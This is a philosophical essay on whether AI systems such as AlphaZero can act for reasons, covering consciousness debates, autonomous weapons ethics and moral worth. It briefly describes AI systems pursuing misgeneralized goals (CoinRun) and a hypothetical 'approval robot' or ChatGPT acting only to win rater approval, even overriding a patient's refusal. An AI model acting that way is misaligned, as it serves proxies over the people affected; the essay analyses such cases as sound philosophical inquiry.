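The dog presumably feels something when it wants the bone, and Véliz thinks such feeling is essential. She focuses on sentience, the capacity to experience pleasure and pain. Sentience is a kind of *phenomenal consciousness*. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it.

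In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves exactly like one, but has no experiences. Véliz uses *moral zombie* for a creature that helps and harms others as people do, but feels nothing. She thinks algorithms already resemble moral zombies in some respects, since they make decisions such as whom to hire.

Her argument runs roughly as follows:

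1. A consideration can be a reason for an agent only if it matters to the agent.
2. Nothing matters to a being that can't feel.
3. Algorithms can't feel.
4. So nothing is a reason for an algorithm.

Véliz is mainly concerned with moral reasons, but she also says that robots have no desires, so her argument would apply to reasons in chess too. Her example is a robot that sees someone struggling with heavy groceries and offers to carry them. She says the struggle is only an instruction to the robot, not a reason, because the robot doesn't want to help and doesn't know what aching arms feel like. Similarly, if someone asks a moral zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, Véliz doubts that the zombie is responding to that reason when it moves. In her view, an agent can change what it does in response to a reason only if it can *feel* the reason's pull.

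She admits she can't prove that algorithms don't feel, though she adds that she can't prove it about rocks either. It seems fair to assume that AlphaZero has no experiences, so her argument depends mainly on step (2).

The groceries example supports that step less well than it seems to. Suppose a robot's only instruction is to take bags from anyone who looks strained. It will take them from an athlete carrying them for exercise. A better robot represents the strain as something people usually want to avoid, predicts whether the person would welcome its help, and leaves the athlete alone. The second robot is doing more than following an instruction about strained faces, even if neither robot feels anything.

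Véliz could say that the person's strain still doesn't matter to the better robot. But if something matters to someone only when she has feelings about it, then step (2) is true by definition, and the dispute is over step (1). We would need a further argument that a reason has to matter in that sense.

### Semler's reply

Semler argues that no such feeling is necessary. She begins with the mental states that theories like Davidson's use to explain action, such as beliefs. In her example, Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country and relies on this belief when she takes her passport to Zurich, but there is nothing it feels like to have it. Semler also points out that the leading theories of belief define it by representation, patterns of behaviour or causal role, without requiring experience.

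Intentions are similar. When Ambre intends to raise her arm, the arm may feel heavy, but the intention itself has no feeling. If intending is a matter of planning, it requires the ability to reason about how to achieve a goal.

Desires are a harder case because wanting something often does involve a feeling. Semler's example is Thea, who wants a marker so she can write on a whiteboard but needn't feel any craving for it. She wants it because she wants to share her knowledge, and Semler thinks this more basic desire needn't involve a feeling either. If Semler is right about all three kinds of state, an entity without consciousness could answer the phone because it wants to talk to a friend and believes the friend is calling.

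Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three capacities. In her example, Aleks can take a quick route home that would injure a bystander or a slow one that would injure nobody.

1. *Sensitivity* means identifying the features that matter morally. Aleks notices that someone would get hurt.
2. *Recognition* means taking such a feature as a reason. Aleks counts the injury against the quick route.
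3. *Control* means letting reasons guide the decision, so that different reasons would lead to a different one. Aleks takes the slow route, but he would take the quick one if the bystander had left.

People often notice others' pain through sympathy, but they can also learn about it from a description or from knowledge of the brain. Semler concludes that sensitivity depends on getting the information, however one gets it. An agent can then recognise the pain as a reason by treating that information as one when it compares actions. To have control, it must weigh reasons against one another and change its decision accordingly, and she sees no need for feeling in that step either.

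Véliz claims that an agent must feel the pull of a reason. Semler argues that Véliz confuses how people usually make moral decisions with how an agent must make them. People sometimes decide without strong feelings, or against them. If we discovered that feelings had played no part in someone's long series of flexible moral decisions, we wouldn't conclude that she had been unresponsive to reasons.

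Semler's case is strongest for control, because control concerns what an agent would do in different circumstances. AlphaZero has a limited form of control, since it would choose a different move if the rook stood elsewhere. Its reasons aren't moral ones, though.

It is less clear whether AlphaZero recognises reasons. Semler says that an agent recognises a reason when information "features as a reason" in its evaluation of possible actions, but this is nearly circular. If it means only that the information raises or lowers the agent's rating of an action, then AlphaZero recognises reasons. If recognition also requires a judgement, AlphaZero probably doesn't, but Véliz would still need to show that judging requires feeling.

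Even if some beliefs have no feeling, it also doesn't follow that a being with no feelings at all could have beliefs. Kaitlyn can bring her belief about Switzerland to mind, and perhaps it counts as a belief partly because she can. Bernáth (2021) had already argued in *Can Autonomous Agents Without Phenomenal Consciousness Be Morally Responsible?* that the usual argument for extending moral responsibility to unconscious agents is insufficient. When Semler discusses moral understanding, she acknowledges the similar problem that the people in her examples are conscious in general, even if they lack particular experiences. She therefore accepts that part of her argument is speculative.

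### What can a zombie show?

Semler also uses zombies but draws the opposite conclusion from Véliz. Since a zombie works exactly like a human, she says, it would use moral concepts in the same way. She imagines one that has harmed someone, can explain why this was wrong, and offers to compensate the victim. She doesn't see why its lack of feeling should stop us from holding it responsible.

Véliz accepts that a zombie would say and do everything a person does, but denies that it would be a moral agent. Semler thinks its abilities are enough for moral agency, even without consciousness. The example can't settle this disagreement, because it gives someone who isn't already inclined towards either view little reason to choose between them.

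Zombies may also be impossible. If having experiences consists in working in a certain way, anything that worked exactly like a person would be conscious, so Semler's zombie couldn't exist. Véliz's objection wouldn't apply to a machine that worked exactly like a person, because the machine would be conscious. This doesn't help the case for AlphaZero, which works very differently from a person. Semler's everyday examples are therefore more useful than her zombie for deciding whether a simpler system could have reasons.

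### Can you want something without feeling anything?

Semler's argument depends on defining desire by its function, which is to combine with belief to produce action. Some theories instead tie desire to pleasure, so that wanting to win the rook involves enjoying the prospect of winning it. A program that can't enjoy anything would then have no desires, and on Davidson's account it couldn't act for reasons.

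Semler replies that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, then the pleasure must be distinct from the desire. That is a good objection to identifying a desire with the pleasure that follows, but someone could instead say that a desire is a disposition to feel pleasure. A glass's fragility is distinct from its breaking, but a glass that couldn't break wouldn't be fragile. Likewise, a being that could never feel pleasure wouldn't have a disposition to feel it.

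A better reason to doubt these theories is that people can lose their capacity for pleasure without losing their reasons for acting. A woman with severe depression may enjoy nothing and still get up to feed her children because they are hungry. She might feel even worse if she stayed in bed, as a defender of the pleasure theory could point out, but that needn't be why she gets up. Semler notes, in discussing moral motivation, that most philosophers reject the view that people always act for the sake of their own pleasure.

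The functional account seems better at explaining how desires lead to action. Pleasure may still matter to whether satisfying a desire is good for the one who has it. AlphaZero might want to win, in the functional sense, without benefiting from a win. Its reward during training was only a number used to adjust its network, so we need not suppose that it enjoyed winning.

### Replies in 2025 and 2026

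Semler argues that genuine artificial moral agents are possible, but says that building one is still a long way off. She also offers a weaker conclusion, that she has at least shifted the burden of proof to those who think moral agency requires consciousness. They must now explain what an unconscious agent with all these capacities would lack.

Philosophers don't seem to have published a detailed reply to this challenge yet, and several recent papers are sympathetic to her view. Formosa and colleagues deny that current AI systems are agents but allow that future ones might have a limited form of moral agency without consciousness. *Artificial Persons* (2026) cites Semler alongside other philosophers who separate agency, welfare or moral standing from consciousness. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) argues that AI can reason morally without any experience, by forming rules and checking them for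 consistency, but leaves open whether full moral agency requires consciousness.

Semler thinks consciousness can matter in other ways. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, she argues that even if unconscious artificial moral agents existed, we would have grounds for requiring that humans make certain decisions. Such agents would differ from people in moral status and in what they feel, and she thinks these differences can matter even if both are moral agents.

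In *Blameworthiness, Control, and Consciousness*, Hatcher argues that people are blameworthy only for responses to reasons they are conscious of, because only those responses involve the kind of control distinctive of persons. He begins with Ken Parks, a Canadian who drove to his mother-in-law's house in 1987 and killed her, apparently while sleepwalking, and was acquitted by a jury.

Parks could steer a car, but he seems to have been unable to respond to the overwhelming reasons not to attack her. That inability might excuse him even if blame doesn't always require consciousness. Hatcher's requirement is also compatible with people responding to reasons they aren't conscious of, since it rules out only blame for those responses. So even if he is right, an unconscious program could make a move for a reason, though nobody could blame it for the move.

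## Why has it been argued that machines cannot act for the right reasons?

People worry much more about *autonomous weapons* than about chess programs, because these weapons would select and attack people without a human approving each attack. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, wants governments to ban them before anyone deploys them. *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015) defends the widespread aversion to such weapons with two arguments, one about moral judgement and one about reasons.

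Some critics of autonomous weapons wanted arguments that better technology couldn't defeat. If a weapon's only fault is that it mistakes farmers for soldiers, engineers may one day fix it. The critics have in mind narrow systems that couldn't, for example, play chess, though even their creators might not understand how they choose targets.

### Can anyone write moral judgement down?

John Danaher sets out the argument about judgement in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), roughly as follows:

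1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if someone can reduce moral judgement to a complete list of principles.
2. Nobody can reduce it to such a list.
3. So a machine can't exercise moral judgement.

Support for step (2) comes mainly from the philosopher John McDowell, who wrote in 1979 that any moral code, however subtle, will seem wrong in some cases if applied mechanically. Suppose a rule forbids shooting anyone who has put down his rifle. It protects a soldier who is surrendering, but also one who needs both hands for a detonator. If we added an exception for people holding detonators, we would need a further exception for someone who is disconnecting one.

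Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that good moral judgement relies on general principles at all. Purves and colleagues add that even philosophers who believe in principles, such as Mill and the followers of Kant, think people need judgement to apply them. They also cite Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of artificial intelligence, who thought that a computer following explicit instructions could never reproduce the unspoken knowledge people use to make decisions. Purves and colleagues leave open what judgement requires, which might be practical wisdom, consciousness, or the ability to adjust one's principles and intuitions until they fit together. Whichever it is, they think a programmed machine can't have it. If they are right, they say, this holds "in every possible world where there are minds and morality".

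Step (1) is the weak step because it assumes that programmers must tell a machine how to respond. Nobody at DeepMind wrote a rule giving move 37 its low prior probability. Danaher points out that a machine could likewise learn its own moral principles from a large set of sample cases. He also mentions brain emulation, which would copy the workings of a human brain on a computer without anyone having to state what the brain knows.

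McDowell was talking about principles that a person could state and then apply without further judgement. A defender of step (1) might point out that a trained network is still a set of instructions, consisting of its weights and the formulas that combine them, but nobody could use a list of several million weights in this way. Even if we call the weights a "code", we have no reason to think that McDowell's argument rules out a code of that kind. To show that no network could have moral judgement, one would have to show that brains do something no computer can reproduce, and the failure of moral rules doesn't show that.

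So even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that writing out moral rules won't produce a moral machine. Learning from examples doesn't guarantee moral judgement either. The CoinRun program learned to run to the end of the level instead of getting the coin. A weapon trained on soldiers' past decisions might likewise learn to spare people in hospital beds instead of people who are wounded. Its decisions would match the soldiers' until it encountered a wounded man lying in a ditch, whom it would not spare.

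Although Semler thinks artificial moral agents are possible, she sets a fairly high standard for having moral concepts. On a common view of concepts, someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Someone with moral concepts should also be able to tell a moral rule from a mere convention. A network that only sorts images into targets and non-targets could probably do neither. But we would learn this by testing the network, whereas Purves and colleagues hoped to settle the matter without testing.

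### The racist and the sociopath

Purves and colleagues accept that a weapon without moral judgement could still be better than a soldier at killing only the people it may permissibly kill. A soldier can misidentify a target, or decide correctly and then fire too late, and machines may be less prone to both faults. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who still picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a weapon with no moral judgement that does so 5% of the time. In a hundred attacks, choosing the soldier would mean fifteen more attacks on the wrong target. It would be hard to justify those extra attacks to the victims by citing the soldier's moral judgement.

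The argument about reasons therefore applies even to a weapon that never picks the wrong target. In outline, it runs:

1. Anyone who kills in war ought to do so for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires taking something *as* a reason, which involves a certain kind of attitude.
3. Machines can't have attitudes of that kind.
4. So a machine that kills does so without the right reasons, and this counts seriously against deploying it.

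Two hypothetical cases support step (1). In the first, a racist longs to kill people of a certain ethnic group. When a country populated mainly by that group invades his own, he joins the army and kills enemy soldiers out of hatred, but he attacks only legitimate targets and never uses disproportionate force. In the second, a sociopath fights in a just war. He takes no pleasure in hurting people, but he doesn't see their suffering as a reason against anything. He also obeys the rules of war, perhaps because he likes following orders.

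Most of us would be uneasy about sending either man to fight, and Purves and colleagues think an autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath. They know that some sociopaths get into armies anyway, but a government that adopted autonomous weapons would be acting more like one that decided to recruit sociopaths in large numbers than one that failed to screen out a few.

Purves and colleagues also appeal to just war theory, which concerns when war is permissible and how soldiers may fight. Thomas Aquinas held that a just war requires a right intention as well as a just cause, so a ruler with good grounds for war may still act wrongly by fighting out of cruelty. Purves and colleagues apply this requirement to individual soldiers. They consider the objection that soldiers' private motives are irrelevant because soldiers act on behalf of the state, and reply that we still care about a police officer's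 intentions when she acts on duty. They also imagine a state that deploys racist soldiers as official policy, where the racism could not be dismissed as private.

These cases show that a soldier's reasons affect what we think of *him*. Purves and colleagues defend the stronger view that an act is right only if the intention behind it is right. But suppose the racist soldier sees an enemy about to throw a grenade into a school and shoots him out of hatred. Surely we shouldn't stop the shot, even if we could. It seems more natural to say that he did the right thing for a terrible reason, just as the corrupt finance minister brought in a good tax. Purves and colleagues also connect their view to Julia Markovits's account of moral worth, which fits the cases better because it concerns the credit an action deserves.

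### Which attitude would the machine lack?

Purves and colleagues mention two accounts of treating something as a reason: Scanlon's, which requires a belief-like attitude, and Schroeder's, which requires salience. They say that artificial intelligence can't have either attitude. They explicitly disagree with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who had assumed that intelligent weapons would have beliefs and desires in at least a loose sense.

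Their confidence seems to depend a good deal on the consciousness objection. They note that some people expect engineers to replicate the human mind one day, including consciousness, but they regard this as a small minority view that faces strong counterexamples. If Semler is right that the relevant states don't require consciousness, step (3) loses this support. Schroeder's account also leaves more room for machines than they suggest, since a predicted capture in AlphaZero's search has much of what he means by salience.

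However, a weapon that acts for reasons might not act for the *right* ones. Suppose a weapon searches ahead as AlphaZero does and approaches a man from the north because he can't escape that way. The blocked escape would play the same part as the knight fork. It wouldn't follow that the weapon attacked him because he was threatening innocent people, or that it gave any weight to his life.

So Purves and colleagues could make their argument without claiming that machines have no reasons. They would need only the narrower claim that moral considerations can't guide a machine in the way the blocked escape does. But that claim is hard to defend "in every possible world" once we allow that other considerations can guide it.

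### A sociopath or an avalanche?

The comparison with the sociopath also fits less well if machines have no reasons at all, because the sociopath has plenty, such as his liking for orders. He presumably disturbs us because he is a person who ought to care about others and doesn't, whereas we don't hold a lack of care against a bullet. We may also worry about what he will do after the war, and that worry is hard to put aside even though the example stipulates that he obeys the rules.

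Robillard (2017) raises a related objection in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, arguing that Purves and colleagues rely on an incoherent idea of a weapon that makes genuine decisions without being responsible for them. In the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017), he says real machine agents would make the world far more morally demanding. If his own account is right, there are "no killer robots, just us".

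This does not follow, because dogs and toddlers decide things without being morally responsible for them. An autonomous weapon might be a minimal agent of that sort, in which case we should compare it with an attack dog rather than a sociopath. We mostly worry that attack dogs will bite the wrong people, and if one never did, few of us would complain that it was biting for the wrong reasons.

A well-designed machine also differs from a sociopath in practice. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* recommends that engineers build military robots that respond appropriately when people blame them, since even good robots will sometimes make mistakes. Correcting itself in this way wouldn't mean that a robot cared about its victims. But a sociopath is dangerous partly because other people's condemnation may have no effect on him, and this robot would respond to it.

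Landmines illustrate a difficulty with the view that a machine can choose without having reasons. An ordinary mine kills whoever steps on it, while a smart mine might recognise civilians and spare them. Purves and colleagues accept that there is a serious objection to the smart mine that doesn't apply to the ordinary one, because only the smart mine would choose whom to kill, and it would do so without the right reasons. They add that it might still be the better weapon overall, since it would spare civilians. But it is odd that making a mine more selective should give it a moral defect. If "choose" means only that the mine has a better trigger, it is unclear why the choice should need a reason behind it.

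Two of the same philosophers later explored what follows if robots aren't agents. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves (2017), in *When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing*, argue that moral prohibitions on certain kinds of action don't apply to robots, because only an agent can violate a prohibition. Many people think, for example, that it would be wrong for a person to kill one person to save five. But nobody thinks an avalanche does wrong when it buries one climber and misses five others, and we would rather it did that than the reverse. Talbot and colleagues conclude that robots should behave like *consequentialists*, who judge actions by their results alone, even if consequentialism is false.

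The people who build the robots are still agents, so Talbot and colleagues think it can be wrong to create a robot that behaves this way. They also argue that when builders are unsure which moral theory is true, it can be permissible, and sometimes obligatory, to build a robot that follows a theory the builders think is false.

This develops the claim that machines have no reasons more consistently, but it undermines the comparison with the sociopath. Lacking the right reasons doesn't count against an avalanche that kills someone. If a robot is like an avalanche, we should ask what its builders and commanders were doing when they released it.

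### The reasons of the people who deploy it

Suppose an officer sends an autonomous weapon against soldiers who are shelling a town. She wants to save the people there, which is a good reason. If she had fired a missile instead, nobody would have asked what the missile's reasons were.

Purves and colleagues can answer that the weapon, not the officer who deployed it, chose the particular people who died, and that it had no right reason for choosing them. But an artillery officer doesn't choose particular people either, since a shell kills whoever is near where it lands. Susanne Burri replies, in a passage quoted in *A case for "killer robots"*, that such weapons needn't be sophisticated moral thinkers. A conscientious officer can restrict them to situations where they can identify conditions sufficient to make killing permissible. Far out at sea, for instance, a warship's commander might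 know that anything flying at the ship above a certain speed is a missile. She then makes the judgement herself, before the weapon selects a target.

This works less well in a crowded city, where the officer can't foresee whom the weapon will encounter. She relies on it to tell combatants from civilians, and her good reason for sending it may not extend to each person it kills. But the natural objection is that she put civilians at too much risk, and that objection doesn't depend on the weapon's reasons.

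Some philosophers think that groups such as corporations can be moral agents. Semler points out that even if a corporation isn't conscious as a group, it has conscious members. Perhaps an army that uses autonomous weapons similarly gets its reasons from the people in it. In that case, an autonomous weapon's lack of moral reasons is no more troubling than that of the army's other equipment, provided the people in charge have thought properly about what the weapon will do.

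Garry Young (2022) gives a different reply in *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* He points out that the soldiers an autonomous weapon would replace don't always act for the right reasons. He argues that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reason is morally preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one.

Whether this follows depends on how bad it is to kill for no reason. Suppose soldiers carry out a hundred killings, ninety for the right reasons and ten out of hatred, while machines would carry out the same hundred for no reason. If all that matters is avoiding bad reasons, the machines are better. But Purves and colleagues think killing without the right reasons is also bad, so on their view all hundred of the machines' killings are bad in this respect. The machines are then better only if a hateful killing is more than ten times as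 bad as a reasonless one. Young's reply is therefore strongest if the machine's lack of reasons is no defect at all, as the comparison with avalanches suggests.

Several philosophers have tried to explain the aversion to autonomous weapons by appealing to respect for the people the weapons kill. Sparrow, in *Robots and respect*, argues that using such weapons fails to respect the enemy's humanity, but he acknowledges that the strongest form of this argument requires the robot itself to do the killing. If the robot is only a means people use to kill, whether its use is disrespectful depends largely on convention. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in a reply also called *Robots and Respect*, say that Sparrow's distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory. Their reply is about respect rather than right reasons, but it makes it harder to explain why an autonomous weapon would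 need to act for reasons when a missile does not.

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins instead propose, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to other human beings, because an artificial agent can't understand the value of human life. On their view, an officer who deploys an autonomous weapon wrongs the enemy soldiers by exceeding what they agreed to. This improves on the comparison with the sociopath, since it explains why the machine's limits would matter without treating the machine as a bad soldier. But it depends heavily on what soldiers have agreed to. They already face mines, which understand nothing, and if the supposed agreement covers those, it isn't obvious why it should exclude a weapon that can tell soldiers from civilians.

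Philosophers still debate the 2015 argument. In *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, Simpson (2024) argues that there is very good reason to think it unsound.

### How much would the objection weigh?

Purves and colleagues call the lack of right reasons a *pro tanto* objection to autonomous weapons, and they don't claim that it justifies an absolute ban. A *pro tanto* objection always counts against using the weapons, but other considerations can outweigh it. If autonomous weapons made significantly fewer mistakes than soldiers, for example, deploying them might be right all things considered. The objection would still apply, much as a doctor still has a reason not to cause pain when she sets a broken arm.

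So someone could accept the whole argument and still choose Danaher's weapon, with its 5% error rate, over his soldier. Whether the argument changes any decision depends on how many extra deaths we should accept to ensure that killing is done for the right reasons. A large number is hard to defend, because the people killed by those extra mistakes should never have been attacked, and they would die so that others could be killed for the right reasons.

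Driverless cars are a further test of this argument, because they may also have to make life-and-death decisions. A car that can't stop in time might have to swerve towards one pedestrian to avoid several, and it would not do so for moral reasons. Purves and colleagues hoped to object to autonomous weapons without also condemning driverless cars.

Purves and colleagues point to the safety record of Google's cars, which they report had driven more than 700,000 miles on public roads without an accident, a distance over which a human driver would have about 2.5. That was encouraging but not conclusive in 2014, since a driver who averages 2.5 accidents over that distance would still have none about 8% of the time. Purves and colleagues also note that passengers choose where to go and can take back control, which gives them more say than they have on an aeroplane. A car's purpose is to carry people,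 whereas an autonomous weapon's purpose includes deciding whom to kill.

These are good grounds for treating cars and weapons differently, but they don't remove the objection. If a life-or-death choice must be made for the right reasons, a car that swerves towards someone is open to the same criticism as a weapon that selects him as a target, even if the criticism seldom applies and is easily outweighed. Yet most of us would ask whether the car's designers had been careful and whether a different design would have saved more people, and wouldn't criticise the car itself.

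## Could a system that acts for reasons in a game act rightly for the right reasons?

Purves and colleagues object to autonomous weapons because they think no machine could kill for the right reasons. The philosopher Thomas Powers had already argued that some future computers will be moral agents because they will act for moral reasons of their own.

### Powers on computers with their own reasons

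Powers starts from Davidson's account of reasons as causes and adds a moral condition. An agent is a moral agent if what it does for its own reasons harms or benefits a *moral patient*, a being whose harm matters morally.

Powers imagines a computer that kills a man called Jones. It represents where Jones is and that he is to be killed, and these representations cause it to attack. Powers says we would be tempted to call this computer a moral agent, but not if an electrical surge had set off the weapon.

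One objection is that the computer's states only have the meaning its programmers gave them. Powers replies by distinguishing *external* intentional states, such as a sentence on a screen, from *internal* ones, which belong to the computer itself. He compares the computer to a child, who gets her DNA and early lessons from other people but grows up to have reasons of her own. He also thinks internal states needn't be conscious, since a book has content without being conscious. But a book's content is external by his own distinction. Othello-GPT's record of the board would be a better example, since it affects the network's predictions whether or not anyone interprets it.

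The moral condition is the weaker part of Powers's account. Suppose AlphaZero plays a six-year-old and beats her so quickly that she cries. If AlphaZero acts for reasons, it has acted for its own reasons and harmed a moral patient. Yet nothing in the program represents the child, so it is hard to see what makes this a moral action. Powers also expects future computers to recognise other beings and value them, and this seems to be the requirement that matters. A program that let the child win because she was upset would be a much better candidate for a moral agent, though we would still want to know why it treated her distress as a reason.

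### Kant's shopkeeper

Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges every customer a fair price because a reputation for honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper does the right thing, but his action lacks moral worth. It is partly luck that honesty is profitable for him.

Philosophers generally agree that an action has moral worth only if the agent's motive makes it no accident that the action is right, but they disagree about which motive does this. Arpaly and Markovits think it is enough for an agent to be moved by the features that make an action right, as a kind shopkeeper presumably is when he charges fair prices because he doesn't want to take advantage of people who trust him. Sliwa (2016), in *Moral worth and moral knowledge*, argues that moral worth requires the motive of a dutiful shopkeeper, who charges fair prices because he knows this is right and wants to do what is right. Zoë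 Johnson King also defends being moved by rightness itself.

Huckleberry Finn is the standard test case. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps Jim escape from slavery even though he believes he ought to turn Jim in. Arpaly thinks Huck responds to what makes helping Jim right, so he deserves credit. On Sliwa's view, Huck can't deserve credit, because he doesn't know that he is doing the right thing.

Michael Smith has argued that good people care directly about things like honesty and their friends' welfare, and that someone who cares only about doing right has a kind of fetish. On this view, the dutiful shopkeeper looks slightly cold. But someone moved by a feature that makes an act right can also act rightly by luck. A nurse who cares only about relieving pain may give a painkiller to a patient who wants one, but she would have forced it on a patient who didn't.

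The nurse's case raises a problem that Isserow (2019), in *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident*, poses for both Kant's followers and their rivals. If a morally worthy action can't be right by accident, it seems that the agent must also be disposed to act rightly in somewhat different circumstances. But we also tend to think that the credit she deserves for what she did doesn't depend on what she would have done in other circumstances. Isserow argues that neither side can accommodate both thoughts without changing what it means by an accident.

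Arpaly's view is the easier one for a machine to satisfy. The machine would have to represent a feature that makes an action right, and that feature would have to influence its choice for its own sake. AlphaZero's search already has a similar structure. Capturing a rook counts in favour of a move because it helps to win, but winning counts whether or not it leads to anything further. A system might avoid a person's suffering for its own sake, as AlphaZero avoids losing.

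Sliwa's view would also require the machine to have a concept of moral rightness, to want to do what is right, and to know that its action is right. AlphaZero's estimate of its chances of winning isn't a step towards any of these.

### Three robots and a sedative

Suppose a care robot brings a sedative to Ruth, a patient who has trouble sleeping. She knows what it is for and refuses it. The refusal is in her chart, and the staff want the robot to respect it. The robot withholds the drug, which is the right thing to do. It might do this for any of three reasons:

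- The *refusal robot* withholds the sedative because Ruth has decided not to take it.
- The *rule robot* withholds it because a rule forbids giving a drug when the patient's chart records a refusal.
- The *approval robot* withholds it because its training rewarded actions that staff approved of, and it predicts that they will approve of this one.

Nobody watching could tell the robots apart that evening, but they would behave differently if the circumstances changed.

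| What changes | Refusal robot | Rule robot | Approval robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth refuses aloud, but nobody has updated her chart | Withholds | Gives | Withholds |
| Ruth changes her mind and asks for the drug, but her chart still records a refusal | Gives | Withholds | Gives |
| A tired night shift would prefer Ruth to be asleep, whatever she wants | Withholds | Withholds | Gives |

We can identify the rule robot by giving it an incomplete or outdated chart, and the approval robot by changing what the staff want. Ward and colleagues' test also identifies the approval robot, because it would have no reason to withhold the sedative if the staff were certain to approve of whatever it did.

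The approval robot is like the prudent shopkeeper, except that it seeks approval instead of profit. The rule robot is harder to classify. The hospital may have written the rule because patients have a right to decide about their own treatment, and a nurse might follow it for that reason. But if the robot represents only the rule and the chart, that reason is the hospital's, not the robot's.

In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) thinks ChatGPT is like the approval robot. OpenAI had people rank answers, trained a model to predict the rankings, and then trained ChatGPT to produce answers that this model scored highly. Semler says that if ChatGPT acts for reasons at all, its reasons concern what people prefer, because it would have produced sexist answers if the raters had ranked those highly. She compares it to a man who refrains from telling a sexist joke only because the women in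 the room would stop talking to him.

The comparison is misleading because Semler imagines ChatGPT with different training but the man only with a different audience. Many kind people would be less kind if their parents had praised cruelty, but this doesn't show that they are kind for the sake of praise. A robot could learn from staff approval to care about patients' refusals, just as the CoinRun program learned a goal other than the one it was rewarded for. To test whether it has, we should keep its training the same and change only the approval it can now expect, as happens on the night shift. Semler acknowledges that children also learn from praise and scolding, but points out that they later become able to reflect on moral principles. That is a real difference, but it concerns the abilities children end up with rather than how they learned.

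Semler classifies this training as model-based, so she also considers whether it could make ChatGPT act for reasons in Butlin's sense. But the separate model predicts how people would rank an answer, not what would happen after ChatGPT gave it. Butlin's argument depends on the system searching through the results of possible actions, which this training doesn't require.

Even the refusal robot may not respond to quite the right thing. Suppose Ruth refuses because she mistakes the sedative for a drug she is allergic to. A robot that responds only to the word "no" will take the sedative away, while one that responds to her right to decide will tell her what the drug is and ask again.

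A failed test also may not show that a system acted for the wrong reason. A nurse might respect Ruth's wishes out of concern for her, yet give in if a supervisor threatened to fire the nurse. It would be harsh to deny the nurse credit for tonight because of what she might do under that threat. Similarly, the refusal robot might act for the right reason tonight even if it would give the drug on a noisy ward where it failed to hear Ruth.

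### Is a good action like a good chess move?

If we want to win at chess, a good move is by definition one that makes winning more likely. Sparks, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, contrasts this with morality, where he thinks "good" has no such definition. An action may be right because it keeps a promise, but "right" doesn't *mean* "keeps a promise", since it is sometimes wrong to keep one.

Sparks thinks moral judgement therefore requires some distance from one's own goals. Whatever someone wants to do, she can ask whether doing it would be good. He points out that the same chess move might be a blunder, a kindness to a child or an attempt to hustle an opponent. AlphaZero can only work out how to win, whereas a person about to beat a tearful six-year-old can also wonder whether she ought to.

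Sparks doesn't find this distance in reinforcement learning. A reward function resembles a moral standard in that the system didn't choose it and it shapes what the system does, but the system can't step back from it. A value function resembles a belief because it predicts reward, and a desire because it guides action, but it doesn't let the system decide which of its motives to endorse.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed a machine that starts out uncertain about what people want and learns it from their behaviour. Sparks thinks this is promising but incomplete. People have at times preferred to keep others in subservient roles because of their race or sex, and a machine that had become certain of such a preference should still be able to ask whether satisfying it is right. He doesn't think such a machine is impossible, but he admits that nobody knows what kind of uncertainty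 it would need.

A follower of Arpaly can reply that people don't always need this distance to act well. When Huck steps back and asks what is right, he gets the wrong answer. He helps Jim because Jim matters to him. Perhaps the refusal robot could likewise withhold the sedative for the right reason without a concept of goodness.

To test this reply, suppose respecting refusals is the robot's only goal. Ruth develops a dangerous infection and agrees to take antibiotics, but that night she is delirious and refuses them. The robot leaves her untreated and she dies. Its designers could avoid this by making it also consider her earlier decision, her state of mind and the danger to her life. The robot would then have to weigh these against each other. AlphaZero can compare an attack on the king with the loss of a knight because both affect its chance of winning, but there is no obvious common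 measure for a patient's refusal and her life.

The robot might learn the weights from examples. Semler describes MedEthEx, a 2006 program that did this for one type of medical dilemma. A medical ethicist gave it cases with clear answers and estimated how strongly three duties applied in each: respecting patients' autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good. The program learned from these cases how to balance the duties in new ones. But it couldn't collect the facts from a hospital room itself or consider anything other than those three duties.

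So the reply to Sparks works for some individual actions. If a robot gives Ruth's refusal the right weight tonight, it may still act for the right reason even though it can't ask whether its weights are correct, just as Huck may despite his mistaken moral theory. But Sparks calls for machines that are good across all the tasks people might give them. For that purpose, a machine that can't notice when its weights are wrong has a serious defect, because it will keep using them in cases its designers never considered.

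### Copying other people's decisions

MedEthEx got its answers from an ethicist. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, imagines a "Moral Decision Machine" that gets them from a database of moral decisions from hundreds of years of human history. Each entry describes the circumstances in detail and records what the person did. When the machine faces a new situation, it finds an entry that is the same in all relevant respects and does what that person did. If Ruth refuses her sedative, it copies what a nurse did when a patient refused a similar drug.

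Gudmunsen argues that the machine responds to moral reasons as well as people do, though its behaviour might be erratic. During a hostage negotiation, for example, it might start by copying a cautious negotiator. If the hostage taker then did something unexpected, the closest match might be a more aggressive negotiator, and the machine would suddenly plan to storm the building.

He also thinks the machine acts for the same reasons as the person it copies, which is doubtful. Suppose the database includes the prudent shopkeeper and the kind one, who charge the same price in the same circumstances. Their entries would be identical because the database doesn't record motives. A machine that copied this price couldn't have inherited one man's reason rather than the other's. Another problem is that finding entries that match in all *relevant* respects already takes moral judgement. If one patient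 refuses a drug freely and another refuses because her son has frightened her, someone has to recognise that this difference matters.

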